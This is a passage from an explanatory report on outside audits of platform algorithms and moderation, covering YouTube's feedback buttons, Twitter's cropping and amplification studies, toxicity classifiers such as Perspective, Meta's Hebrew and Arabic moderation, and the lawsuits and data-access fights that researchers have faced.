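Mozilla's next study, *Does This Button Work?* (2022), was a randomized experiment. The extension added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube for 22,722 volunteers. For some, pressing it sent YouTube one of four signals that any user can send, while for a control group it sent nothing. Mozilla then counted later recommendations that resembled the rejected video, using software trained on pairs of videos that people had compared. If the control group got 100 of these recommendations and another group got 88, the signal had prevented 12% of them.

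| Signal sent to YouTube | Similar recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube replied that Mozilla had misunderstood how its systems work, and that the buttons were not meant to block whole topics because doing so could create echo chambers. The second point is partly reasonable, since someone who rejects one cooking video may still want others. But most users had no way of learning that "not interested" did so little.

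A test with sock puppets produced a very different result for the same button. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) describes accounts that watched videos on one topic until it filled their recommendations, then repeatedly used one method to get rid of it. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. The puppets had short histories and pressed the button at every opportunity, while Mozilla's volunteers had years of viewing history and pressed it when they chose. Mozilla's result is therefore the better guide to what most people get from the button, though the sock-puppet study shows that it can work for someone persistent. YouTube is not known to have changed the buttons in response to either study.

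### Twitter's photo cropping

Twitter used software to crop large photographs to fit its timeline. In September 2020, Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted pictures showing that Zoom had failed to recognize a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview then showed only Madland, who is white. Other users began testing the software with tall images that had one face at the top, another at the bottom and blank space between them. In the best-known test, it picked Senator Mitch McConnell over Barack Obama whichever face was on top.

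Twitter's cropping software scored each point in a picture by how likely people were to look at it, and centered the crop on the highest score. A tiny difference in score between two faces could therefore crop one of them out. On October 1, Twitter apologized and acknowledged that cropping this way could cause harm, according to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*.

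Users had picked their own examples, so their tests could not show how common the problem was. Twitter's researchers ran a larger test on random pairs of faces and published the results and code in May 2021. They found that the cropping algorithm departed from equal treatment by 4% in favor of white people over Black people, and by 8% in favor of women over men. This confirmed the users' complaint but suggested a much smaller bias than the viral examples did. Twitter removed automatic cropping for standard photographs that month, and users could check the change by posting a picture.

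That summer, Twitter paid outsiders to look for other faults in the software it had dropped. Bogdan Kulynych won its bias competition and received $3,500. Kulynych generated artificial faces, altered them step by step, and found that the software favored those that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entrant found that it favored Latin script over Arabic. Twitter's own test had not covered age, weight or language. The competition carried little commercial risk because Twitter no longer depended on the software, but it showed that outsiders with the code could quickly find problems the company had missed.

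### Twitter's test of political amplification

Twitter also had something that YouTube's auditors lacked, a group of real users who did not get the algorithm. When it introduced a ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a timeline that showed posts in order of time. In October 2021, Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, most of them at Twitter, published a comparison of the two groups in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. They defined amplification as:

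(reach of a set of posts in the ranked group ÷ reach in the time-ordered group) − 1

The calculation adjusts for the sizes of the groups. Amplification of 0% means ranking made no difference to reach, and 100% means ranking doubled it. The study used posts from elected politicians between April and August 2020 and found that ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries, the exception being Germany. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. The study found no evidence that ranking favored extreme parties over moderate ones.

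Twitter published this result although it was likely to anger people on both sides. It said its researchers would investigate the cause, which it did not yet know and which could have been the ranking software or how users responded to different politicians. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed the team that had done this work and the cropping study. The company is not known to have published an explanation since. Outsiders cannot repeat the original test, because only the company can assign users to a timeline at random and see everything they are shown.

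### What X's published code shows

On March 31, 2023, Twitter published much of its recommendation code, around the time it began charging researchers for data. Musk, who soon renamed the company X, said that outsiders would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. People who read the code quickly found labels that marked posts by Democrats, Republicans and Musk. Twitter deleted the labels, which it said it had used only for statistics.

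Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the version of the code that X released in September 2025, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the software and data behind it. X had left old parts in place, so they had to exclude code that the current timeline never uses. In 13 places, they reached something that the timeline needed but X had not released.

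The ranking formula is one example. Software predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it, share it and so on. X multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The code contains 30 weights, all set to zero, and X supplies the real values when the system runs. The effect of a weight is easy to see with two invented posts:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if a reply counts the same as a like | Score if a reply counts 27 times as much |
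|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.59 |

Post A ranks above Post B only when the weights are equal. The figure of 27 comes from documentation published with the 2023 release. Nobody outside X knows the current number, and the software that predicts the probabilities is also missing from the release.

The code was more informative about paid accounts. In 2023 it multiplied the scores of posts by subscribers with blue checkmarks by four for the author's followers and by two for everyone else. The 2025 timeline no longer uses those boosts. Its prediction software does take the author's checkmark status as an input, so paying may still help, but readers can't tell from the code by how much.

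X now also uses Grok, its language model, to label posts as spam, violent or low quality. The release shows where X can use these labels, but not the instructions Grok follows or how often it is wrong. One label records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, this label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicts this. They could not check what other X software does with the label.

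An auditor of published code also has to trust that the company runs it. Musk said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but this public version received only two substantive updates in the next two and a half years. The audit does not cover the separate, rewritten version that X published in January 2026. The earlier release is most useful for helping auditors decide what to ask for, such as the 30 weights or the scores of identical posts with and without a checkmark.

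### Facebook's political groups

In October 2020, shortly before the US election, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that Facebook had stopped recommending political groups. The Markup could test this claim because it was already paying a national panel of people to use Citizen Browser, a program that regularly saved what Facebook showed them.

In January 2021, The Markup reported that the recommendations had continued through December. Almost a quarter of the 100 groups that Facebook recommended most to Trump voters on the panel were political. In a reply to Senator Ed Markey, Facebook blamed technical problems, and Zuckerberg announced that the company would make the policy permanent and apply it worldwide. The Markup kept the panel running, and between February and June 2021, just under a third of the panel's 2,315 members received at least one recommendation for a group that supported a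 politician or political organization.

The panel was too small to estimate how many such recommendations Facebook made in total, and some groups are hard to classify. But Facebook had promised to stop these recommendations entirely, while YouTube had promised only to reduce recommendations of "borderline" content. The Markup could therefore show that Facebook's filter had failed by pointing to a group openly campaigning for a senator, without needing the company's figures or an agreed definition of "borderline".

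## Automated moderation, 2017–2026

Platforms and news sites use software to find comments and posts that break their rules. The software can flag speech the rules allow or miss speech they forbid. Auditors have found that both mistakes affect some groups far more than others.

### How a toxicity classifier scores text

A toxicity classifier estimates how likely readers are to find a piece of text abusive. The best known is Perspective, which Google and its sister company Jigsaw launched in February 2017. To build it, they collected millions of comments from publishers and asked panels of ten people to rate them on a scale from "very toxic" to "very healthy", according to *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). The software learned which wording went with bad ratings, and it scores new text from 0 to 1. A score of 0.7 means about seven in ten readers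 would find the text toxic, according to *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025). Each website chooses a threshold and decides whether to delete comments above it or send them to a human moderator.

A classifier can learn to penalize a harmless word. If most of the training comments that contain "gay" are insults, raters will correctly mark them as toxic, and the classifier will learn that "gay" predicts toxicity. It may then give a high toxicity score to "my brother is gay". Training data is often this lopsided. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that, in one standard collection of posts, 85% of the sentences containing neutral terms for minority groups were labeled hate speech.

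Dialect can cause the same problem, and in this case the labels themselves may be wrong. If raters mistake a friendly phrase in African American English for an insult, software trained on their labels repeats the mistake.

Auditors measure this with the false-positive rate:

false-positive rate = harmless comments flagged ÷ all harmless comments

Suppose a site receives 900 harmless comments in mainstream American English and 100 in African American English, and its software flags 45 of the first group and 20 of the second. The false-positive rates are 5% and 20%, so speakers of African American English are four times as likely to have a harmless comment flagged. The overall false-positive rate of 6.5% hides this difference. As with face recognition, a higher threshold for flagging would reduce these errors, but the software would miss more abuse.

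### Perspective and its critics

The first outside test came within weeks of Perspective's launch. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* took example phrases from Perspective's website and showed that small changes to the text could lower their toxicity scores. That August, other users tested short sentences containing identity terms and found that harmless ones could score as toxic. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) attributes this to the training data, in which most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic.

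According to a summary by Hartmann and colleagues, Sap and colleagues later found that features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech labels than features of the English that white Americans typically use. The study examined classifiers and their training data in general, so it did not measure how often Perspective made this mistake.

In response to the criticism about identity terms, Jigsaw researchers led by Lucas Dixon published 77,000 artificial sentences that let anyone swap one group's name for another and compare the scores. Jigsaw also released Civil Comments, a large collection of labeled comments, along with documents describing how well its models performed. By 2020, *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* credited Perspective with improving greatly in response to its critics.

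Later audits found that some of the problem remained. Röttger and colleagues used their HateCheck tests on Perspective and found that it made fewer errors than the research models they compared it with and showed no consistent bias against particular groups. But it did poorly on negation, reclaimed slurs, and counter-speech, in which people repeat hateful language to argue against it. Dias Oliva and colleagues, by contrast, found that Perspective systematically penalized LGBTQ people. After Jigsaw updated the model in 2022, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, reported "troubling shortcomings" in several categories of toxic language. They had written their examples to be difficult, so the result doesn't show how often Perspective failed on ordinary comments.

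In the most recent check on identity terms, in 2024, Hartmann and colleagues ran Dixon's sentences through Perspective and four other services. All five still gave higher scores to sentences with LGBTQ terms, so Perspective's fix was partial at best.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, which leaves little time for another test. Jigsaw says it is closing the tool because AI has advanced and fewer customers want a separate tool for this task. It does not mention the audits. In 2021 Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and *The New York Times* was among its customers. Many researchers used its scores to measure toxicity on other platforms, and nobody will be able to rerun those studies with the same tool after it shuts down.

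### Five commercial services compared

Perspective received far more outside attention than its competitors. Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to Perspective and to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. (Google's own service is separate from Perspective.) The text came from four English collections that people had already labeled as hateful or harmless, with roughly equal amounts of each. The table gives results for two of them. Civil Comments consists of fairly long comments in which the hate is mostly explicit. The Social Bias Inference Corpus has more stereotypes and veiled insults.

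| Service | Civil Comments: harmless text flagged | Civil Comments: hateful text missed | Social Bias: harmless text flagged | Social Bias: hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

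Perspective did well on Civil Comments, but Jigsaw had published that collection. The researchers also measured how often a service scored a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on the threshold. Perspective did so 97% of the time on Civil Comments, in line with Jigsaw's own figures of 97% to 99%, but only 70% to 83% of the time on the other three collections, so a customer who relied on Jigsaw's figures would have expected too much.

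Google's service had the worst result for a single group. In a collection of 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them hateful, it flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

The researchers tested whether the group names were responsible by comparing pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they named a majority or a minority group. Terms for gay people raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale. Terms for Latinos mostly lowered it slightly, perhaps because the training data contained too few examples of hate against Latinos, in which case the software would also miss more of that hate. OpenAI's service showed the least bias in this test.

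The auditors then hid words in misclassified sentences to see which had most influenced the score. Words such as "gay" and "jews" led the services to flag harmless text, while words such as "lucky" and "brave" helped hateful text get through. As a result, a post that insults a group without using slurs or the group's name can be less likely to be flagged than a post by a member of that group describing their own life.

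These error rates depend on the original labels, which are sometimes doubtful. When the researchers reread a sample of flagged sentences that had been labeled harmless, they judged 2% to 13% of them, depending on the service, to be hateful. Such cases are too few to explain Google's rates. One of the four collections was partly machine-written, though the researchers found similar kinds of failure in posts by real people.

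None of the five companies is known to have replied to the audit or announced a change because of it. Google had already told customers in its documentation not to depend on the scores "for reliability or accuracy", which leaves each customer to find the errors. The researchers designed their test to be reused, but most of the companies disclose little about when they update their models, so if a later audit found lower error rates, it would be hard to tell which update had produced them.

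### The words Google blocked for advertisers

A list of banned words is much simpler than a classifier and should be easier to audit. Google kept such a list for advertisers who wanted to place ads on YouTube videos about a particular subject. An advertiser typed in a keyword, and Google suggested videos unless the keyword was on the list.

Reporters at The Markup found the data channel through which Google's ad portal fetched these suggestions, and sent keywords to it directly. Gibberish returned a response that meant Google had found no videos. Profanity returned a different response, which meant Google had blocked the word. The reporters could therefore identify blocked terms without seeing the blocklist.

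The Markup first tested 86 phrases associated with hate for YouTube ad placements, and Google blocked only 18, according to Marketing Brew's *Google's Blocklist Full of Questionable Holes* (2021). The Markup then asked four advocacy groups for terms about racial and social justice and narrowed their suggestions to 62. Its *How We Discovered Google's Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021) reports that Google fully or partly blocked 20 of these in November 2020. Google blocked "Black power" but not "white power", and "Muslim fashion" but not "Christian fashion".

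Google did not dispute the method or the findings. It blocked "white power" and the other hate terms that the reporters had contrasted with the social justice terms, but it left "Black Lives Matter" blocked. It also blocked 32 more of the 62 social justice terms, including "Black excellence" and "civil rights", which raised the share blocked from 32% to 83.9%. A spokesperson declined to explain the changes. This was leveling down of the kind that researchers feared in Meta's housing ads. Google treated the two sets of terms more alike, but advertisers who wanted to support videos about racial justice had fewer ways to find them.

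Google also made the response for newly blocked words identical to the response for gibberish. The reporters could recognize the new blocks only because the same words had produced videos a few months earlier. Anyone who tries a new word now and gets nothing can't tell whether Google has blocked it or has no videos to suggest. The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021) concluded that Google had "shielded itself from future scrutiny" of its keyword blocks. Google did not explain the change and may have had another reason for it.

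The test covered only the keyword search for advertisers in the United States, so it did not show whether Google kept ads off the videos themselves. Input reported that Google said other safeguards had prevented ads from ever running against the hate terms, but the test could not check this.

### BSR's review of Meta's moderation in Hebrew and Arabic

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, Palestinian users complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing their posts. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, asked for an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta hired the consultancy BSR and gave it access to internal data. BSR also interviewed staff and users and examined individual cases. BSR published its findings in September 2022.

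BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content, relative to the number of speakers in the region. Hateful posts in Hebrew were more likely to stay up. One reason was that Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none that worked in Hebrew. The Arabic software was probably also less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, and some posts may have gone to reviewers who did not speak it. In one case, a contractor working from a US government list of terrorist groups blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which hid posts about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam. BSR found no intentional bias but did find policies and practices that affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

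BSR did not publish the data behind these conclusions because it did not consider the data reliable enough. It also had no figures on how much content in each language broke the rules, so differences in what people posted could explain some of the difference in removals. BSR wrote in its report that readers should not consider it an audit.

Of BSR's 21 recommendations, Meta (2022) accepted ten, accepted four in part, promised to study six and declined one, a call to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media. In its final update, Meta (2025) counted 16 as fully implemented, one as in progress and four as closed without further action. The 16 include four that Meta says it was already carrying out in September 2022, which its earlier updates counted separately. Meta's definition of "complete" also includes partial implementation. The table shows what outsiders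 can learn about some of the main recommendations.

| BSR's recommendation | Meta's last reported status | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Build working Hebrew classifiers | Complete | Meta's word, with no accuracy figures |
| Send Arabic posts to reviewers who know the dialect | Complete | Meta's description of a system launched in November 2024 |
| Review the ban on praising dangerous organizations | Complete | Meta's published rules, which now ban "glorification" instead |
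| Add staff to handle urgent reports from partner groups | Complete | Meta's account of better tools, with no staff numbers |
| Disclose government requests to remove posts that break Meta's rules | In progress | No figures yet |
| Count antisemitic, Islamophobic and similar attacks separately | No further action | Meta cites limited resources |

In November 2023, two months after Meta (2023) had marked its Hebrew classifier complete, the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh ran something like an outside test of it. The group submitted 19 ads in Hebrew that called for killing or expelling Palestinians, then the same ads in Arabic. Facebook approved all of them within an hour, according to 7amleh's *Meta Should Stop Profiting from Hate* (2023). The group stopped the ads before anyone saw them.

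A Meta spokesperson said that the approvals were mistakes but did not answer when asked whether they pointed to a problem with the classifier, according to The Intercept's *Facebook Approved an Israeli Ad Calling for Assassination of Pro-Palestine Activist* (2023). It is unclear whether Meta used the classifier on ads. Meta also approved the Arabic ads, despite having had an Arabic classifier since at least 2021, so the fault may have been in its ad review. The test is strong evidence that ad review failed, but weak evidence about how the classifier handled ordinary posts. Soon after the October 7 attacks, Meta admitted internally that it was not using the classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data, according to the Middle East Institute.

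That autumn, Meta also lowered from 80% to 25% the confidence its software needed to remove Arabic posts, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Intercept. A lower threshold makes wrongful removals more likely, and those were BSR's main finding about Arabic.

In October 2024, 12 civil society groups asked Meta to publish the Hebrew classifier's precision (the share of flagged posts that break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that it catches). In their letter, reproduced in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), the groups acknowledged that Meta had made important improvements but called its overall effort insufficient. Meta's final update, in December 2025, did not include the figures. Even if Meta released them now, outsiders could not compare them with those for May 2021, because BSR published no error rates for either language.

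## Blocked accounts, closed data tools and lawsuits, 2018–2026

A company that controls outsiders' access to its data can prevent an audit instead of responding to it. Until 2018, outsiders could collect a lot of data from Facebook by registering an app and using the company's application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. No one at Facebook asked what they were studying. Facebook then closed many of its APIs, mainly because of how one researcher had used them.

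### The privacy argument

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had supplied the data, which he collected through a personality quiz app. About 270,000 people had installed the app, and Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect information about their users' friends. Facebook estimated that the quiz had gathered data on up to 87 million people. In April the company cut back what apps could read from pages, groups and events, and in 2019 it agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion and supervise outside developers more closely.

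Platforms have serious reasons to restrict researchers as well as marketers. Kogan was an academic whose volunteers had agreed to take part, and Facebook could not see what happened to the data after it left the platform. Volunteers can consent to sharing their own data, but a social media feed consists mostly of posts by other people, who have not consented. Hackers can steal data even from a careful university team. The company cannot get the copies back, and regulators may hold it responsible for the loss. A rule without exceptions is therefore safer for the company than judging which researchers are honest.

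This justifies limits on what researchers collect and how they store it, but an independent body could decide who has met those limits, so the company under study doesn't need to.

Facebook's first alternative was Social Science One, a partnership with academics that began in 2018 and gave approved researchers data about the links people shared on Facebook. In 2021, Fabio Giglietto, a researcher in Italy, found that this data did not match figures Facebook had published elsewhere. Facebook had mistakenly left about half of its US users out of the data. Researchers had been using it for more than a year.

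### NYU's Ad Observatory

Through data donation, researchers could get data from users instead of the company. In 2020, a New York University team led by Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy released Ad Observer, a browser extension that collected the political ads volunteers saw and Facebook's explanation of why they saw them. Facebook's public archive of political ads did not show how advertisers had chosen their audiences.

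Facebook told the team to stop in October 2020, weeks before the presidential election, but the team carried on. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts. According to Gizmodo Australia, the researchers said this happened hours after Facebook learned that they would also study its role in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. The timing is suspicious, though Facebook had already objected to the extension ten months earlier.

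Facebook said it had acted "in line with our privacy program under the FTC Order" (Fortune, 2021). Two days after the shutdown, Samuel Levine, a senior FTC official, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that it was inaccurate to suggest the order had required it. Levine added that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, a passage that a U.S. Senate (2021) letter to Facebook repeats. Reuters' *U.S. FTC says Facebook misused privacy decree to shut down ad research* (2021) reports that Facebook's spokesman had already backed away from the claim that the order required the shutdown, in comments to *Wired*.

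The senators also asked what evidence Facebook had that the project exposed people who had not consented. Mozilla, which had reviewed the extension's code, said it did not collect friends' posts. The people other than volunteers whose information it did collect were mainly advertisers, who have a much weaker claim to privacy than a volunteer's friends, so the general privacy argument was weak in this case.

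Facebook had no control over volunteers' browsers, and the extension kept sending data. But the team lost access to the political-ad archive and to CrowdTangle, a Facebook tool for tracking public posts. In a tweet that Verdict reproduced, Edelson wrote that the team had used its access to find flaws in the archive and misinformation in political ads, and to study whether Facebook amplified partisan misinformation. The dispute led researchers to form the Coalition for Independent Technology Research in 2022, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio, et al* (2026).

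### AlgorithmWatch's Instagram project

On March 3, 2020, AlgorithmWatch began a similar project on Instagram, which Facebook owned. Volunteers installed a browser add-on that copied their feeds, so the researchers could compare what accounts had posted with what Instagram showed first. In a first analysis that June, based on 26 volunteers, pictures of women in underwear or swimwear were 54% more likely to appear than their share of posts would predict, and pictures of bare-chested men were 28% more likely. Facebook called the work "flawed in a number of ways", according to PetaPixel's *Facebook Shut Down Research Firm Investigating Instagram's Algorithm* (2021). The researchers acknowledged that they could not conduct a precise audit.

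The sample later grew to about 1,500 people. According to AlgorithmWatch, the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* used the donated data to show that far-right posts appeared higher in volunteers' feeds. Volunteers may not be typical users, but a larger sample over several years could have shown whether Instagram's ranking changed.

In 2021, Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that its add-on broke Instagram's terms of service. Engadget's *Researchers shut down Instagram study following backlash from Facebook* reports that Facebook spoke of "more formal engagement" if the group did not resolve the issue. AlgorithmWatch, a small nonprofit that could not afford to risk a lawsuit, took this as a threat to sue and ended the project on July 13. Facebook told the Daily Caller News Foundation that it had made no such threat and had looked for ways to continue the project while protecting privacy.

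### Twitter ends free access

Twitter had been the easiest large platform to study. From 2021, approved academics could download up to 10 million posts a month without charge, including old ones. In February 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, it announced the end of free access. Musk said scammers running automated accounts were abusing the free service. The new basic plan cost $100 a month and had a monthly limit of 10,000 posts, a thousandth of what academics had been able to download for free. *Wired* reported that packages for large customers started at $42,000 a month.

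Botometer, an Indiana University tool that estimated whether an account was automated, could no longer assess new activity and relied on old data. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research surveyed 167 researchers, who described 30 canceled projects, 47 stalled ones and 27 that had moved to other platforms, Reuters reported in November 2023. Researchers who had lost projects may have been more likely to reply, so the survey does not show what share of all Twitter research stopped. Researchers who kept their old data could still analyze the past, but few could afford to repeat a large study to see whether the platform had changed.

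### CrowdTangle and its replacement

In 2016, Facebook bought CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which public posts were getting the most likes, comments and shares. Journalists could use it to watch a rumor spread within minutes. In 2020, the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose used it to publish daily lists of the most popular link posts on Facebook. Right-wing commentators often held most of the top places.

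Facebook objected that these counts measured reactions, not how many people had seen a post. A post that angers a small audience can draw more comments than one that millions scroll past. But AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle* pointed out that outsiders could not check the reach figures Facebook preferred. Facebook broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021 and stopped accepting new users in 2022. Meta closed the tool on August 14, 2024, less than three months before the U.S. presidential election, although Mozilla and many other groups had asked it to wait.

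CrowdTangle's replacement, the Meta Content Library, adds view counts and comments, so researchers can now examine the difference between engagement and views that Facebook had complained about. But applicants must belong to an academic or nonprofit research institution, which excludes most commercial newsrooms, and a center at the University of Michigan reviews their proposals. Researchers do much of their analysis inside a controlled computing environment and can export only some of the data. This protects privacy but makes the results harder for others to reproduce.

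The closure mainly ended fast, public monitoring by journalists, local fact-checkers and election observers. Academics with time to apply lost less.

### The 2020 election studies

Facebook gave the best access to researchers it had invited. In 2020, it let 17 outside academics, led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, design experiments on real users' feeds during the US presidential campaign, which no uninvited auditor could have done. Facebook employees handled the raw data, so users' records stayed inside the company. To limit Facebook's influence, the academics took no pay from it, registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, and had the final say over the papers' content. Facebook could object only on privacy or legal grounds.

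The first results appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. Three papers described experiments that ran for about three months on users who had agreed to take part:

| Change to the feed | Effect on what people saw | Effect on the people |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, without ranking | More political and untrustworthy content, less uncivil content on Facebook | Less time on the platforms, no detectable change in polarization |
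| No reshared posts | Less political news, including from untrustworthy sources | Less knowledge of the news, no detectable change in opinions |
| About a third less content from like-minded sources | Less uncivil language | No detectable change in polarization |

A fourth paper used data on 208 million American users and found that conservatives and liberals saw largely different political news. In another experiment, published in 2024, leaving Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the election reduced people's polarization little or not at all.

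Meta presented the 2023 papers as further evidence that its platforms do not cause harmful polarization, but the papers do not establish this. Changing one person's feed for three months cannot undo years of earlier use, and it does not change the feeds of politicians, journalists or that person's friends.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project for several years without pay from Meta. He judged the research rigorous and the academics honest, but in a *Science* article titled "Independence by permission" he advised against using the project as a model. Only Meta's employees knew how the data worked, so the academics could miss questions that an outsider would not think to ask.

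In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Facebook had made emergency changes to its ranking around the election, partly to reduce misinformation, while the experiment on unranked feeds was running. Using data on shared links that Facebook had given to academics, they estimated that the share of misinformation in users' news views had fallen by at least 24%. The ranked feed used for comparison therefore contained less misinformation than usual.

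Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of posts in the ordinary ranked feed come from untrustworthy sources, that the emergency changes cut this to 3%, and that an unranked feed has 5%. Turning off the ranking during the experiment would then raise the share of untrustworthy content by two thirds, compared with a quarter in normal times.

Andrew Guess and colleagues, who had run the experiment, stood by their results and replied that they had never claimed the findings would hold under every version of the algorithm. The objection weakens their finding about opinions less, since even a large difference between the feeds produced no detectable change in opinions. But a reader who took the study as a test of Facebook's usual algorithm would have been misled. Bagchi's team could show this only because Facebook had released a second dataset.

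### What US law allows testers to do

Auditors who work without a platform's permission have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a federal crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorized access, and lets some victims sue. If a website's terms of service determine what counts as authorized, an auditor who opens an account under a false name in violation of those terms could be committing a crime.

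The ACLU challenged this reading in 2016 on behalf of researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination using fictitious profiles. One of them, Christian Sandvig, had warned in 2014 that the act discouraged sock-puppet audits. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge in Washington ruled that breaking a website's terms is not by itself a crime under the act. Since the planned research was not criminal, the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protects it. The ruling does not bind other courts.

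The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in June 2021. *Van Buren v. United States* concerned a police sergeant who took money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use for his job. The court held that people exceed their authorized access when they enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open whether a contract can lower the gate or only a technical barrier such as a password can.

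Neither decision prevents a company from suing for breach of contract. In 2022, an appeals court ruled that the data company hiQ probably did not violate the act by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. But later that year, a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

An auditor's legal risk depends partly on whether the audit requires logging in. In 2024, a federal judge in California found that Meta's terms did not forbid the company Bright Data from scraping public pages while logged out. The ruling helps auditors who study public posts, but not those who need to see a personalized feed, because sock puppets and data donors both log in, and people who open accounts agree to the terms. X added to the risk in November 2024 with terms that set damages of $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects beyond its daily limit.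 Some AI developers have since offered limited safe harbors to people who test their models.

### X sues its critics

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, reported in June 2023 that it had flagged 100 hateful posts by paying Twitter subscribers and that Twitter had left 99 of them up. Twitter's owner, X Corp., sued the following month. It accused CCDH of scraping posts for an earlier report and of using another organization's login to Brandwatch, a commercial analysis tool. The company demanded tens of millions of dollars for lost advertising.

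X's lawyer made a version of the privacy argument in court. According to Courthouse News, the lawyer said it was not up to CCDH to decide that a higher cause excused breaking the rules. Judge Charles Breyer replied that X had not mentioned security in its estimate of its losses. In March 2024 he dismissed the case under a California law against using lawsuits to punish public criticism. He wrote that X was "far more concerned about CCDH's speech than it is its data collection methods" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

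X appealed, arguing that the case concerns data security, which free-speech rules do not protect (MediaPost, *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*). In a 2024 brief, the digital rights group EFF and others argued that a company should not recover losses from a damaged reputation by calling them breach-of-contract damages. The appeals court heard the case on September 30, 2026, and had not ruled when the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* last reported on it. Even if CCDH wins on this point, companies could still sue over losses caused by the scraping itself, such as the cost of overloaded servers.

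The second case concerned the method of a sock-puppet audit. In November 2023, Media Matters, a left-leaning media watchdog, published screenshots of ads from IBM, Apple and other companies beside pro-Nazi posts on X. Several advertisers left, and X sued Media Matters in Texas. X argued that Media Matters had forced the result by using an account that followed only extremists and large brands, but it did not deny that the ads had appeared beside the posts. In the complaint, as quoted in Wccftech's *The “Thermonuclear Lawsuit” Lobbed By Elon Musk’s X Against Media Matters*, X says the account generated 13 to 15 times as many ads per hour as an average user saw.

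This criticism is fair if a reader takes the screenshots as evidence of how often such pairings happen. The screenshots show only that X's safeguards could fail. Even a single failure was relevant, because X's chief executive had promised advertisers protection from this kind of content. But Media Matters could have avoided much of the dispute by reporting how many ads it had loaded to find its examples.

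The court has not settled the question. In August 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the suit, reasoning that Media Matters had targeted advertisers with headquarters in Texas (Fortune, 2024). He later refused to move the case to California (Law360, *X Corp. v Media Matters for America et al*). In December 2025, an appeals court lifted an order that had stopped X from also suing in Ireland and Singapore. By then, Media Matters said it had spent millions of dollars on the fight (Bloomberg Law, *X Can Proceed With International Lawsuits Against Media Matters*, 2025). In the latest known ruling, reported in April 2026, a judge ordered Media Matters to give X its employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*, 2026).

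Both defendants, CCDH and Media Matters, kept publishing. CCDH estimated in 2026 that X's Grok had produced three million sexualized images in 11 days. But Media Matters laid off about a dozen employees in 2024, and most researchers in the coalition's 2023 survey feared that X would sue them over their work.

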